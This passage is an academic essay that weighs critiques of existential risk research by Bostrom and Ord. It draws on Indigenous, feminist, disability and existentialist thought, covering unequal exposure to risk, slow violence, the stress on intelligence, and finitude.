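Whyte's account of the Menominee, a people of the western Great Lakes, illustrates that evidence. They once moved with the seasons through a region of 10 million acres. The United States confined them to a reservation of about 200,000 acres and, in the twentieth century, ended its recognition of their government. In the 1850s the Menominee set up a timber enterprise designed to keep their forest standing while they logged it, and the forest still supports many kinds of plants and animals. They later won back federal recognition, founded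 a college and restored the sturgeon whose habitat settlers had destroyed.

It matters for this case that the Menominee kept some land, built institutions that could outlast one generation, and could sell timber to the working economy that surrounded them throughout. After a worldwide collapse, no such economy would exist. Their history is therefore good evidence about how a people holds together under severe loss, but weaker evidence about rebuilding industry from nothing.

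The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed relying on living people's survival skills, in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He reasoned that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society and might have to start by hunting and gathering. He suggested stocking an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" who were disciplined enough to wait until it was safe to come out. They might rotate in from a protected region where others kept practising the skills.

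Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He says he did not care about their race, and asks how repopulating the Earth with people of colour could promote whiteness.

Hanson is right to reject the charge of slavery. The passage that Mitchell and Chaudhury quote mentions no force, and "disciplined" most naturally means that the recruits would need self-control. But neither that passage nor the longer one Hanson reproduces mentions consent, pay, or what foragers might want to do with the world if they inherited it. In his plan, they start a return to farming and then to industry. Whyte's complaint fits the proposal better than the charge of slavery does. He says that even well-meaning allies treat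 Indigenous peoples as resources for "the advancement of humanity", or as people from an earlier age who hold the secret of living in balance. A researcher could answer him by asking survivors to help decide what counts as recovery, as well as how to achieve it.

In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a scholar of existential threats, a colleague recalls that Sears shared the article during a conversation in September 2020 and grappled with what he saw in his own bibliographies.

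### Who "we" are

Researchers who study risks to humanity usually write about what "we" have done and what "we" stand to lose. Stacy Alaimo argues that pictures of the whole species excuse the viewer from responsibility, because someone looking at the planet from far above sees neither the people in a flood nor their own connection to it. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff argues that the universal "we" of the Anthropocene silences the people it supposedly includes, because it "fails to notice its subjugations". *Endgame Philosophy* cites both. Schuster and Woods add that the machines meant to save everyone will need minerals, and that companies have taken such minerals largely from Black and Brown communities whose safety counted for little.

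One of the two omissions here is who causes the harm. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in *Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019* (2022) that the highest-emitting tenth of the world's people produced 48 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the lowest-emitting half produced 12 per cent. Saying that "humanity is changing the climate" is accurate about total emissions but misleading about nearly everyone's contribution to them. Someone who wants to reduce the danger needs to know whose emissions to cut.

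The other omission is who bears the harm, which a figure for the whole species does not show. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide harvest failure that would kill one per cent of eight billion people.

0.1 × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

| Who is exposed | Chance of dying for each exposed person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.1% | 8 million |
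| Only the poorest tenth | 1% | 8 million |

The total is the same in both rows, but in the second the danger is ten times greater for someone in the poorest tenth and zero for everyone else. The two cases also call for different remedies. Extra grain stores in rich countries would do some good in the first case, but would help in the second only if somebody moved the grain. Unequal exposure also gives the people with the most money and power the least reason to act. Schuster and Woods quote Molly Wallace, who wrote *Risk Criticism*, on companies that move dangerous work to places with weak regulation. Such a company can report that it has reduced its risks even if it has only moved them elsewhere.

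Researchers can still write "we", since human extinction would kill everyone. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro (2017) use the pronoun in *The Ends of the World*. They expect the coming catastrophe to begin with "the destitute masses" but say that it "will hit us all in one way or another". In an interview with the magazine Electra, they argue that the Earth's future of inequality, disaster and forced migration will resemble present-day Brazil. They can speak of a shared danger because they also say who will face it first and who is not responsible for it.

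Schuster and Woods wrote in 2021 that Bostrom's scenarios contain no insight into the unequal distribution of risk. That criticism is fair to his 2002 essay, but it was already less fair to researchers who had begun to study vulnerability and exposure, and it has become less fair since. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues mapped where extreme heat is likely to coincide with politically fragile states, and found a large overlap. They also included inequality in their explanation of how warming could become a global catastrophe. *Democratising Risk*, also written from inside the field, argues that the field's dominant approach does not represent most people's values.

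The omission of race is harder to repair by adding a variable. In the neighbouring discipline of international relations, Andrew Rosenberg (2024) argues in *Race and systemic crises in international politics* that race is central to this century's systemic risks, including climate change. A map of heat and fragile states can show where people are exposed, but historical research is needed to explain why they live there and why their states are weak.

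### Slow violence

In a 2011 book, the literary scholar Rob Nixon coined the term "slow violence" for environmental harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, mostly among the poor. Few people recognise it as violence, since there is no explosion to film and victims may fall ill decades after the cause. Nixon writes about the Ogoni people of the Niger Delta, where oil fouled farmland and creeks, and about Ken Saro-Wiwa, the novelist who campaigned for them until Nigeria's military government hanged him in 1995. Nixon is interested in such writers because people won't act on slow harm until someone makes it visible.

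Schuster and Woods use his term against Bostrom, who they say watches for quick and dramatic risks. They contrast the runaway greenhouse effect Bostrom describes, which would leave Earth as hot as Venus, with the unspectacular work of protecting water and replacing coal and oil.

The charge is not quite accurate, because several of the disasters Bostrom describes are extremely slow. In a "crunch", resources could run down over generations, and a "whimper" might take longer than the whole of history so far. He includes gradual processes if they would end in a permanent loss for the whole species, but leaves out gradual harm that would not. Pollution in a delta, for example, can shorten lives for a century without making human extinction any more likely, and nothing in his framework would bring it to a researcher's attention.

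Later researchers have narrowed this gap in two ways. For those who study vulnerability, slow violence matters as a cause of later catastrophe, because a society already short of soil and water may not survive a shock it could otherwise absorb. Kuhlemann goes further. She is concerned with harm to living people, so she has reason to count the damage in the delta even if no larger disaster follows. Nixon would agree more with her position than with the claim that poisoned farmland deserves study because it might bring down a civilisation.

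Ursula Heise, a scholar of literature and the environment, describes a related change in how people imagine danger. In Thaler's summary of her work, older environmental writing presented the apocalypse as a sudden break with a more or less peaceful rural present. From the 1990s, many people instead came to see themselves as living in a crisis that they could reduce but never end. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro likewise contrast a single devastating event with a process in which droughts, floods, crop failures, epidemics and wars make one another worse, and they remark that this slow violence seems to be speeding up.

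The accuracy of Bostrom's estimate of future lives depends on which picture is right. If people will go on dwelling in crisis, Thorstad's objection applies and the estimate is far too high. Heise's history of how people have imagined danger cannot settle how dangerous the future will be, and neither can Bostrom's assumption that the danger will pass.

### Other species

Existential risk researchers study threats to intelligent life, and they usually consider other species as food, sources of disease or parts of an ecosystem that keeps people alive. Winona LaDuke, an Ojibwe writer and activist, sees a "direct relationship" between the loss of cultural diversity and the loss of biological diversity. In a passage that Schuster and Woods quote, she says that more species have disappeared in the past 150 years than in all the time since the Ice Age, and that over 2,000 Indigenous nations in the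 western hemisphere have gone extinct.

Two things can disappear together because one depends on the other or because something else destroys both. Clearing a forest for cattle drives out both the people and the jaguars, which would be enough to produce the pattern LaDuke describes. The Menominee case supports her stronger claim, because there the people whom settlers had confined brought back the fish that settlers had driven out. But the relationship does not always protect species. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand, ancestors of the Māori, wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries of arriving. Whyte himself criticises scholars who romanticise Indigenous peoples as living in harmony with nature, and says that his ancestors had many flaws.

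In *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016), Whyte says that Indigenous conservationists tend to look after particular plants and animals whose lives have been entangled with those of a human community, often for many generations. A species count does not show when such a relationship ends. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro describe peoples who draw the line between humans and animals differently. In many Amazonian myths, people existed before the world did, and some of them turned into the animals, plants and rivers of today. Each species is then a kind of people, and what a biologist calls the environment is a "society of societies". On this view, a risk to humanity is hard to separate from a risk to other beings.

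Scholars of animal extinction have built a field around the study of these relationships. The anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose worked for decades with Aboriginal people in northern Australia. In *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011), she wrote about the dingo, which farmers poison and which her Aboriginal teachers regard as kin. She used the term "double death" for killing on a scale that also destroys the ability of living things to renew themselves. In *Imagining Extinction* (2016), Heise asks why a few species attract grief and money while most disappear unnoticed, and finds part of the answer in the stories people tell, often about their own nation or modernity.

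Thom van Dooren's *Flight Ways* (2014) describes the effects of mass vulture deaths in India. Farmers gave their cattle a painkiller that poisons vultures, and the birds died in enormous numbers after eating the carcasses. Carcasses were then left to rot, and packs of stray dogs grew on the extra food, which increased the danger of rabies. The Parsis of Mumbai, who leave their dead to the birds, could no longer carry out their funerals as before. Van Dooren argues that an extinction begins long before the last animal dies and continues long afterwards, as the lives organised around the species are disrupted.

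In 2021 Schuster and Woods said that nobody in existential risk research seemed to have studied how the history of animal extinction bears on human extinction. There was at least one counterexample. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), reasoned from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, the probability of surviving that long would be

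(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷

or less than one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly lower, and checked the result against the extinction rates of other mammals.

The paper answers the critics' claim but does not address their interest in animals. It uses mammal species only as data on how long species last. The three researchers were estimating the risk from natural causes, so they also excluded extinctions caused by people, which are the ones Rose and van Dooren study. Gary David O'Brien has since argued, in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* (2024), that longtermists should count the animals of the far future as well as the people. His argument includes animals because they have wellbeing, but it still gives no weight to a species itself or to its ties with a people.

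Ćirković argues from natural history that new forms of life need not destroy older ones. Bacteria did not die out when more complex cells evolved, and birds prospered alongside mammals. He uses this to counter the fear that posthumans or intelligent machines would replace humanity. His examples show that replacement is not inevitable, but they omit the closest comparison, the arrival of a species with much greater technological power. The moa, for instance, died out soon after humans reached New Zealand.

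He is also impatient with environmental sentiment. He quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who wrote in 1848 that travellers could enjoy the Scottish Highlands only after there were roads, bridges, inns and some protection from robbers, and he infers that the love of nature is a product of civilisation. But Macaulay was writing about visitors. People already lived in those glens, and the British army had built many of the roads to control them. A tourist's pleasure in a waterfall may well depend on inns, but the Menominee were attached to their forest before there were any inns there.

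Ćirković comes close to LaDuke in worrying that cultures are growing more alike, because a single destructive ideology could then spread everywhere unchecked. If he is right, the loss of a people leaves everyone else less protected, which gives existential risk researchers their own reason to care about it. Like the space advocate Robert Zubrin, he blames modern communications and hopes that settlements in space will restore variety, but he does not mention conquest. He compares today's world to Easter Island, for its idols, its parochial beliefs and its unwillingness to deal with the wider world. In the early 1860s, slave raiders from Peru carried off a large part of that island's population, and the few captives who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only 111 islanders were left. Because these losses came from contact with the wider world, the island is a poor example for Ćirković and instead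 supports Whyte's argument.

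## Intelligence as the thing to be preserved

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which specifies an ability rather than a species. All people are equally members of *Homo sapiens*, but they differ in intelligence, and officials have used those differences to decide who could have children, who could enter a country and who belonged in an institution. Critics therefore ask why the word "intelligent" appears in a definition of the worst thing that could happen.

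Bostrom wanted to avoid tying value to biology. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, quotes his 2013 remark that there is no reason to suppose the biological concept of a species tracks what people have reason to value. Torres argues in *emile p torres on ethics of human* (2023) that if "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and whatever descendants it may have, *Homo sapiens* could as a result disappear for ever without human extinction having occurred. On Bostrom's wording, a civilisation of thinking machines could inherit the future, but a planet of forests and elk could not. In their interview with The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods object to privileging human intelligence over all other species. Colebrook objects to what the same preference implies about other people.

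### Colebrook on disability

In *Lives worth living*, Colebrook (2018) connects extinction with disability. According to Pleniceanu's *Book review after extinction*, Colebrook holds that the idea of extinction always implies the questions of what life is worth living and what is worth saving. She criticises the utilitarian side of liberal politics, which she traces back to the Greek ideal of a rational, capable subject, for asking these questions. She sets the dependence of all human beings against that ideal. She calls the question of whether a life is worth living "offensive" in the military sense, an attack on people who do not fit a narrow idea of the normal. Once someone has to measure who matters enough to save, rescue from extinction becomes associated with genocide.

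The argument is easiest to assess when applied to Bostrom's definition. If intelligence must survive but the human species need not, then people matter for an ability that some have more of than others, which makes it possible to rank them. A permanent loss of that ability would count as a form of extinction even if everyone stayed alive, but the destruction of a people would not count as long as equally able people remained elsewhere.

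Colebrook, in *Losing the self?*, calls extinction of this kind "self-extinction", the capacity to destroy "what makes us human". She lists it alongside the mass extinction now beginning and the extinction of species that humans have already destroyed. We can't say that what makes us human has gone without first deciding what it is, and if we decide it is intelligence, we imply that a person who never had much of it was never fully human.

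Bostrom's entry on "dysgenic pressures" supports this reading better than the definition does. He suggests that advanced civilisation may depend on enough people being intellectually talented, and that humans might instead evolve into a less intelligent species, which he calls *Homo philoprogenitus*, the lover of many offspring. These descendants would be numerous, and he gives no reason to think they would be unhappy. He dismisses the danger in practice, but the entry makes clear that he would regard the decline in intelligence itself as a loss.

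He could reply that he is concerned with what a society needs. A town needs surgeons, but that does not make surgeons' lives worth more than their patients'. Similarly, a doctor can want to restore someone's sight without thinking that blind people's lives are worth less. Bioethicists still disagree about whether their usual vocabulary respects this difference between the value of an ability and the value of a person's life. In *Why we Must Change the Bioethical Terminology*, Rebecca Bennett (2025) argues against the phrases "lives not worth living" and "worthwhile lives", which John Harris and many others use.

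H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind" (1904) separates the two ideas. A sighted climber falls into an Andean valley where everyone has been blind for generations. He expects to rule the inhabitants, but he stumbles about in their windowless houses while they farm and build without difficulty, and their doctor offers to cure him by removing his eyes. In 1939 Wells published a new ending, in which the visitor sees that the mountainside is about to collapse and nobody believes his warning. The villagers' lives are no worse than his in either version, but in the later one sight would have saved them. A researcher can likewise say that losing intelligence would leave people more exposed to disaster, without ranking anyone. Bostrom's classification goes further, because a society can be in a crunch without any such disaster.

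### Wynter's "master code"

The Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter describes how an ability becomes a test of humanity. Her term "master code" refers to the basic opposition by which a society tells full human beings from failed ones. Medieval European Christians divided redeemed spirit from fallen flesh. By the time of the conquest of the Americas, Europeans were dividing the rational from the irrational, and they placed Indigenous and enslaved African people among the irrational. After Darwin, they divided people into those whom evolution had selected and those whom it had "dysselected". Wynter argues that at each stage one group's picture of itself, which she calls "Man", is treated as the definition of the human. Woodard (2022), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, links her work to the study of extinction and genocide, and says that a narrow definition of the human, presented as universal,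 was central to the disasters of European colonialism.

Wynter's history adds a precedent to Colebrook's argument. "Rational" once seemed neutral, as "intelligent life" may now, and "dysgenic" is uncomfortably close to "dysselected". This doesn't prove anything against Bostrom, because a later writer may use a word differently, and his "intelligent life" includes all the peoples whom the colonisers excluded. The master code is more useful as a warning that if membership of humanity depends on an ability, in practice the people who already have power will probably judge who has it.

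Wynter does not give up on the species, however. *Sylvia Wynter on being human as praxis*, edited by McKittrick, includes a long dialogue between the two titled "Unparalleled Catastrophe for Our Species?" Wynter objects to the group that has described itself as the whole of humanity, and she wants a description that fits everyone.

### A threshold or a scale

"Intelligent life" may only mark who could inherit the future. On this reading, intelligence is a threshold like the minimum voting age, and exceeding it brings no extra votes. Bostrom's arithmetic fits this reading because it gives all 10¹⁶ future lives equal weight, regardless of intelligence. But the threshold has to apply to a whole form of life, since newborn babies and some people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail it as individuals.

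Intelligence also cannot be all that Bostrom wants to preserve. *The misfit prodigy* describes his best-known thought experiment, in which a powerful AI system assigned to improve a paperclip factory turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The system originated on Earth and is more intelligent than any human. If Bostrom wanted to preserve only intelligence, this outcome would be a success, but he meant the story as a warning.

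The ranking that worries Colebrook comes from another word in the definition, "potential". Potential can still go unfulfilled after a threshold has been met. Bostrom judges humanity by how far it develops, and he counts greater mental powers among the things it ought to attain. Replacing "intelligent" with "human" would still leave the destruction of a people outside his definition, because it is a local harm. Colebrook's argument is therefore right about part of Bostrom's scheme, but the word "intelligent" contributes less to these problems than it seems to.

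### Højme's argument from *Dialectic of Enlightenment*

Adorno and Horkheimer wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in exile in the United States during the Second World War, to understand why a civilisation that had promised to free people from fear and superstition had sunk into barbarism. One of their examples is Odysseus, who has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his oarsmen's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can listen without steering towards the song. He defeats the Sirens only by binding himself and making other men row without hearing the song. Adorno and Horkheimer argue that people who master nature in this way also have to master themselves and one another. They think that once people accept as real only what they can calculate and control, they submit to the results as their ancestors submitted to fate, and reason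 turns back into myth.

Højme argues that transhumanists repeat this reversal. His argument runs as follows.

1. Enlightenment thinkers tried to end fear by bringing everything within the reach of knowledge, because "the mere idea of the 'outside' is the real source of fear".
2. Thinking that tolerates nothing outside itself has the authority of a myth. Mathematics acquires that authority when people treat it as beyond question.
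3. Transhumanists continue the Enlightenment project. Bostrom says so himself in his history of the movement.
4. Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first depends on a single category of humanity, on values that hold for all of it, and on a calculation about future lives.
5. Transhumanists therefore fall back into myth. They present posthumanity as the natural goal of the species and lose sight of the lives that people are living now.

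The second premise is too broad. Højme accepts that it applies to human rights, because every universal concept leaves something out. But he also relies on the philosopher Judith Butler, who calls a life "grievable" if its loss would count as a loss, and who says that people who can't count on food, shelter or help become ungrievable. The demand that every life should be grievable is as universal as anything in Bostrom. Adorno thought people needed universal concepts but should keep looking for what those concepts missed. These omissions are a good reason to use "humanity" with care, but they don't make every use of the word a myth.

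The fourth premise misdescribes part of Bostrom's case. Højme says that on "Parfitian population ethics" extinction is infinitely worse than losing 99.9 per cent of humanity. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, and assuming that the survivors recover, extinction is many times worse, but not infinitely so.

10¹⁶ ÷ (0.999 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,250,000

A finite loss has to be weighed against other losses once its probability is low enough. The name is also unfair to Parfit, who thought that adding up wellbeing led to the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

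Højme's complaint about universal values has a similar weakness. He quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) which says that most philosophers must be wrong about ethics and that people are very likely still making grave moral mistakes, which suggests Bostrom does not think he knows the values of all humanity. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine could help find out what people truly want, and that people could then review its answer. Højme asks how fallible people could check such a machine, and whose wishes it would start from. Bostrom concedes that the machine might serve the people in the starting group better than those left out. That concession supports Højme's point about what a universal category leaves out more clearly than anything in the definition of existential risk.

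The conclusion depends on what "myth" means. The word does not fit Bostrom if it means a belief that progress is inevitable, because he spends most of the 2002 essay on ways humanity might never become posthuman. It fits much better if it means a goal that believers have stopped questioning.

### Who would get a seat

Højme ends by imagining that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that people can survive only by leaving in a few spacecraft. He expects the wealthy, the powerful and the well connected to take the seats, and points out that Cold War governments planned to save officials, senior officers and royalty. The film *Deep Impact* (1998) has a milder version. As a comet approaches, the United States government prepares caves for a million people, reserves 200,000 places for those with useful skills, and fills the rest by a lottery that excludes almost everyone over fifty.

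Colebrook's later book, *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), is about post-apocalyptic cinema. Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues interviewed her in *Extinction and the Anthropocene* (2022), shortly before the book came out, and explain that its title is a symptom of the problem, not a recommendation. She tells them that people fear losing "the species in a self-recognising form", by which she means people who think of themselves as subjects with rights shared with all other humans. Not everyone who has lived has had that sense of themselves, and she argues that efforts made "in the name of the human" have ended many other worlds, including those of stateless peoples. In *Extinction and Post-Apocalypse*, Colebrook calls the post-apocalyptic imagination "hyper-humanist" and says it rules out any ethics of extinction. She goes on to reject survival as a goal, but her point about whose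 way of life a rescue preserves does not depend on that.

The question in her title arises only when places are limited. If engineers deflect the asteroid, they save everyone on Earth, including people no government would have given a seat. Bostrom has this kind of benefit in mind when he calls reductions in existential risk global public goods. The objection is much stronger against bunkers, refuges and space colonies, because somebody has to choose who goes in. A planner who took Højme and Colebrook seriously would fund deflection first, and would want a fair way of allocating places before building any refuge.

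### When staying human counts as failure

In an essay drafted in 2007, Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four groups. Their names are neutral descriptions, but comparing the groups with his 2002 classes of disaster shows how little he would count as success.

| Future | What happens | Place in the 2002 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Intelligent life ends | A bang, if it is sudden and premature |
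| Recurrent collapse | Civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly | A crunch, if people never become posthuman |
| Plateau | People stay roughly as they are | A crunch, if it is permanent |
| Posthumanity | People or their descendants pass far beyond present limits | Possibly a success, but also possibly a shriek or a whimper |

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods say the idea that merely remaining human is a kind of existential threat "boggles the human mind". They also think the "okay outcome" in maxipok is misleadingly modest, since a future in which humanity is just okay counts as a failure. Their reading of the 2002 scheme is correct.

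But they make posthumanity sound harder to reach than Bostrom does. In their account, people remain on a plateau unless they live much longer, remove most causes of suffering, and develop minds at least two standard deviations above the present human maximum. In his 2007 essay, Bostrom requires only one change from a longer list, which includes psychological suffering becoming rare. A society of people with ordinary minds and lifespans would therefore count as posthuman if psychological suffering were rare. This makes "posthuman" a strange word for the category, but it also means that a society can qualify without anyone becoming more intelligent.

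The entry on "technological arrest" is harder to defend. In this crunch, the technical obstacles are too great for humanity ever to become posthuman, even without a tyrant, war or blunder. But if the obstacles are absolute, humanity never had the potential to become posthuman, so it has lost nothing, and by Bostrom's own definition there has been no catastrophe. The entry makes sense only if the transition was possible and people failed to manage it; otherwise, Bostrom is using "potential" to mean just what transhumanists had hoped for.

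Bostrom's two estimates of the future lead to opposite judgments of a plateau. The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes ordinary human lives on Earth, so a plateau is the good that extinction would destroy. His larger estimate is an expected 10⁵² years of conscious life, of which a plateau would contain only a minute fraction.

10¹⁶ lives × 100 years per life = 10¹⁸ years

10¹⁸ ÷ 10⁵² = 10⁻³⁴

If each year of life has the same value, permanently settling for a plateau would destroy almost all of humanity's expected value. It would pass either of Greaves's suggested thresholds, so a billion years of decent human life would rank as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Nothing has gone wrong in those lives, and they count as a disaster only because the imagined alternative is so large. Someone who rejects the larger estimate can still accept Bostrom's case against extinction, which holds on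 the smaller one, and need not regard staying human as a failure.

Schuster and Woods reply to Bostrom by quoting Picasso, who supposedly said "We have invented nothing" after seeing the Palaeolithic paintings at Lascaux. They argue that art and ethics also enlarge experience, and that nobody knows what a much wider education in art and the environment would do for a society. The paintings do show how much people can achieve on a plateau. But the people who made them probably buried nearly half their children, as people in most societies did until the nineteenth century. One can admire the paintings and still be glad that humanity left that plateau. Clean water, better food and vaccines helped people leave it without becoming posthuman.

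### Ord's definition

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He drops Bostrom's word "intelligent" but keeps "potential". According to *Democratising Risk*, the most popular definitions are still Bostrom's and "more abstract, but very similar" versions of them.

Colebrook's objection no longer applies to its most obvious target, but it does not disappear entirely, because Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. A moral agent is someone who can act on moral reasons. This too is an ability, and infants and some adults with severe cognitive impairments lack it. Ord uses it to include new kinds of agents, not to exclude anyone, so it does not imply a ranking of people. Colebrook's question would arise again if moral agency were the only reason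 humanity mattered, but Ord has other reasons. He counts it as a catastrophe if people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, however capable those machines are.

The change does not answer Wynter's objection, because she thinks one group has taken the word "humanity" for itself. Højme's argument applies only partly to Ord, who still writes about a single humanity with a single potential but does not rest his case on a sum over future lives. He also appeals to what people owe past generations and to virtues a civilisation should have, such as patience and prudence.

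Schuster and Woods say that Ord's definition makes a plateau an existential failure, but this is doubtful if the plateau is temporary. Ord recommends that humanity make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before it does anything irreversible, such as changing human nature. He does include a world that renounces all further technological progress among the dystopias that people might choose, but his reason is that natural risks would eventually destroy its people. People who chose to remain human forever but kept improving their defences against asteroids and disease would face less of that danger. Ord's definition does not settle whether they would have destroyed their potential, because that depends on how much of what is worth having lies beyond human limits.

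## The word "existential" and the philosophy of finite life

Ord changed the definition of "existential risk" but kept the name. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) object to the name. They say they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means, and that researchers use the word only to mean that all of human existence is in danger.

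The word also belongs to existentialism, a family of philosophies that start from the experience of being a particular person, who has a body, will die, depends on others, and has to decide how to live without any guarantee of being right. The Danish writer Søren Kierkegaard began this line of thought in the 1840s, and Martin Heidegger (who disliked the label), Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir developed it in the twentieth century. These writers treat finitude, the condition of being mortal and limited, as basic to a human life. Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom treats finitude as a fault to repair, and that his plan for protecting human existence would therefore abolish it.

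### One adjective with two meanings

An obvious reply is that the critics are playing on a word. "Existential" is older than existentialism, and its plainest meaning is "concerning existence". Logicians, for example, call a statement existential if it asserts only that something of a certain kind exists. Bostrom needs only this plain meaning, just as an economist can write about a depression without discussing sadness. The tradition that the critics use against Bostrom also has little in common with his work apart from this adjective.

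If researchers had called their subject "terminal risk", nobody would complain that they neglect Kierkegaard. But the critics could still claim that people might survive and lose what makes survival worth having, and that the future Bostrom hopes for would involve such a loss. Those claims are about value, and they need an answer whatever the field is called.

Existentialist writers had also thought about extinction. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), Kierkegaard imagined generations replacing one another like leaves in a forest, and asked how empty life would be if nothing could save them from oblivion. Friedrich Nietzsche, in an essay he drafted in 1873, told a fable about clever animals on a distant star who invented knowledge and died when the star cooled. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Sartre wrote that humanity now had the means to destroy itself and would have to choose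 every day to go on living, a situation that fits both meanings of "existential."

### Care and ambiguity

Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) is the critics' main source for what "existential" should mean. Heidegger thought people are involved with things long before they examine them, whereas many earlier philosophers had begun with a mind that looks at objects and wonders how it can know them. A carpenter reaches for a hammer because the roof leaks and winter is coming, and studies the hammer as an object only if it breaks. The hammer matters for fixing the roof, which matters because the carpenter has a life to look after.

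Heidegger called this way of existing "care". He illustrated it with a Roman fable in which Care shapes a figure out of clay, Jupiter gives it spirit, and Care, Jupiter and Earth argue over who owns it. Saturn rules that Jupiter will get the spirit back at death and Earth will get the body, but Care will hold the creature as long as it lives. Mortality is part of care because people who will die have to let some possibilities go, whereas if they had unlimited time they could put off any choice without losing anything.

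Care in Heidegger's sense describes a prison guard as much as a prisoner, so it does not imply kindness. Schuster and Woods, quoting the theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa, accept that caring can also control and oppress people. They also complain that Heidegger's human being has no race, sex or parents and never eats. For a less abstract account they turn to Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about living as a woman and as a Black man in societies that treated somebody else as the normal human being. This helps, but Heidegger's description still does not show that people ought to protect one another. To show that, the critics have to supply a moral premise themselves.

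Beauvoir's idea of ambiguity is easier to apply to risk research. A person is an object in the world, which others can count or injure, and also a subject who sees the world from inside and makes choices. Neither description can replace the other. A patient looking at her scan can see the tumour as her doctor does, but for her it may also be the end of everything she was going to do. An estimate of expected deaths describes people only from the outside. Planners need such figures, but on Beauvoir's account even accurate ones leave out how people see their own lives.

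She also imagined life without death. In her novel *All Men Are Mortal* (1946), Raimon Fosca, the ruler of a medieval Italian city, drinks a potion that makes him immortal. He can no longer be brave, because he has nothing to lose. Everyone he loves dies, and after several centuries the causes they believed in look much the same to him.

### Whether superintelligence would remove what it was meant to save

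Schuster and Woods fear that Bostrom's programme would turn everyone into something like Fosca. A superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, could find a solution to each new danger, but in exchange people would give up their limited power to decide for themselves. Nothing would be "existential" in the older sense, because nobody would have to live with risk or work out what to do about it. Schuster and Woods call this an attempt to "de-existentialize the human" and think it is self-defeating. They quote the French philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who held that a being without anxiety would have to be infinite, and that the idea of such a being is self-contradictory.

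But a very long life is still finite. Someone who lived for ten thousand years could die in an accident, and Heidegger emphasizes that death is certain and could come at any moment. Fosca's trouble is that he cannot die at all, and no technology could put someone in that condition. The critics themselves say later in the chapter that even transhuman minds would have to face the end of the stars. If so, a superintelligence could at most postpone the effects of finitude.

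Their charge is more convincing when it concerns freedom, but they often conflate freedom with vulnerability. They say, for example, that de-existentializing people would echo political projects that destroyed whole peoples. But prisoners in the Nazi camps lost almost all power over their own lives while becoming far more vulnerable to death. A vaccinated child is less vulnerable than an unvaccinated one and no less free. Making people safer therefore does not in itself make them less human; the danger arises when they can get safety only by letting someone or something else decide for them.

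The critics ask, for example, whether chess is still a game if a computer program always wins. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play. Tournament organisers forbid players to consult a computer during a game, because two people who only carried out a program's moves would no longer be playing each other. A stronger player need not spoil the game as long as people choose their own moves. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if machines did everything better. He suggests, among other things, that they could set themselves artificial goals, as players do. Fosca would probably doubt that such goals could sustain anyone for several centuries.

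Anders Sandberg, a researcher who long worked with Bostrom, ran an informal poll of transhumanists and found that many were "clearly existentialist in outlook" and had joined the movement in search of a meaningful life. Schuster and Woods think these people are trying to use the existential condition to escape from it. That seems too quick, because Sartre taught that people have no fixed nature and make themselves what they are through their choices. Choosing to alter one's body could therefore be an exercise of existential freedom. Schuster and Woods accept this for trans people, since they defend their freedom to redesign their bodies. Their quarrel with transhumanism is really over who would control the technology and who could get it, and they note that no new technology has ever reached everyone equally.

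### Hecker and the technological understanding of being

Three years before *Calamity Theory*, Hecker's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), also compared Bostrom's work with Heidegger's. It starts from the puzzle that existential risk research draws on many disciplines but hardly at all on history or political theory. Researchers therefore tend to think they are almost alone in their concerns. Hecker replies that philosophers were already writing about technology and human survival in the decades after the Second World War.

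The phrase in the thesis's title refers to an argument from Heidegger's later work, above all his essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954). Heidegger thought the common view of technology as a set of tools that humans make and control was correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the way of seeing that makes modern machines possible. People who see the world this way treat everything as a supply to store, rearrange and use more efficiently. An engineer planning a power station, for example, sees the Rhine as a source of water pressure. Heidegger called this outlook "Enframing" and the things people see this way "standing-reserve".

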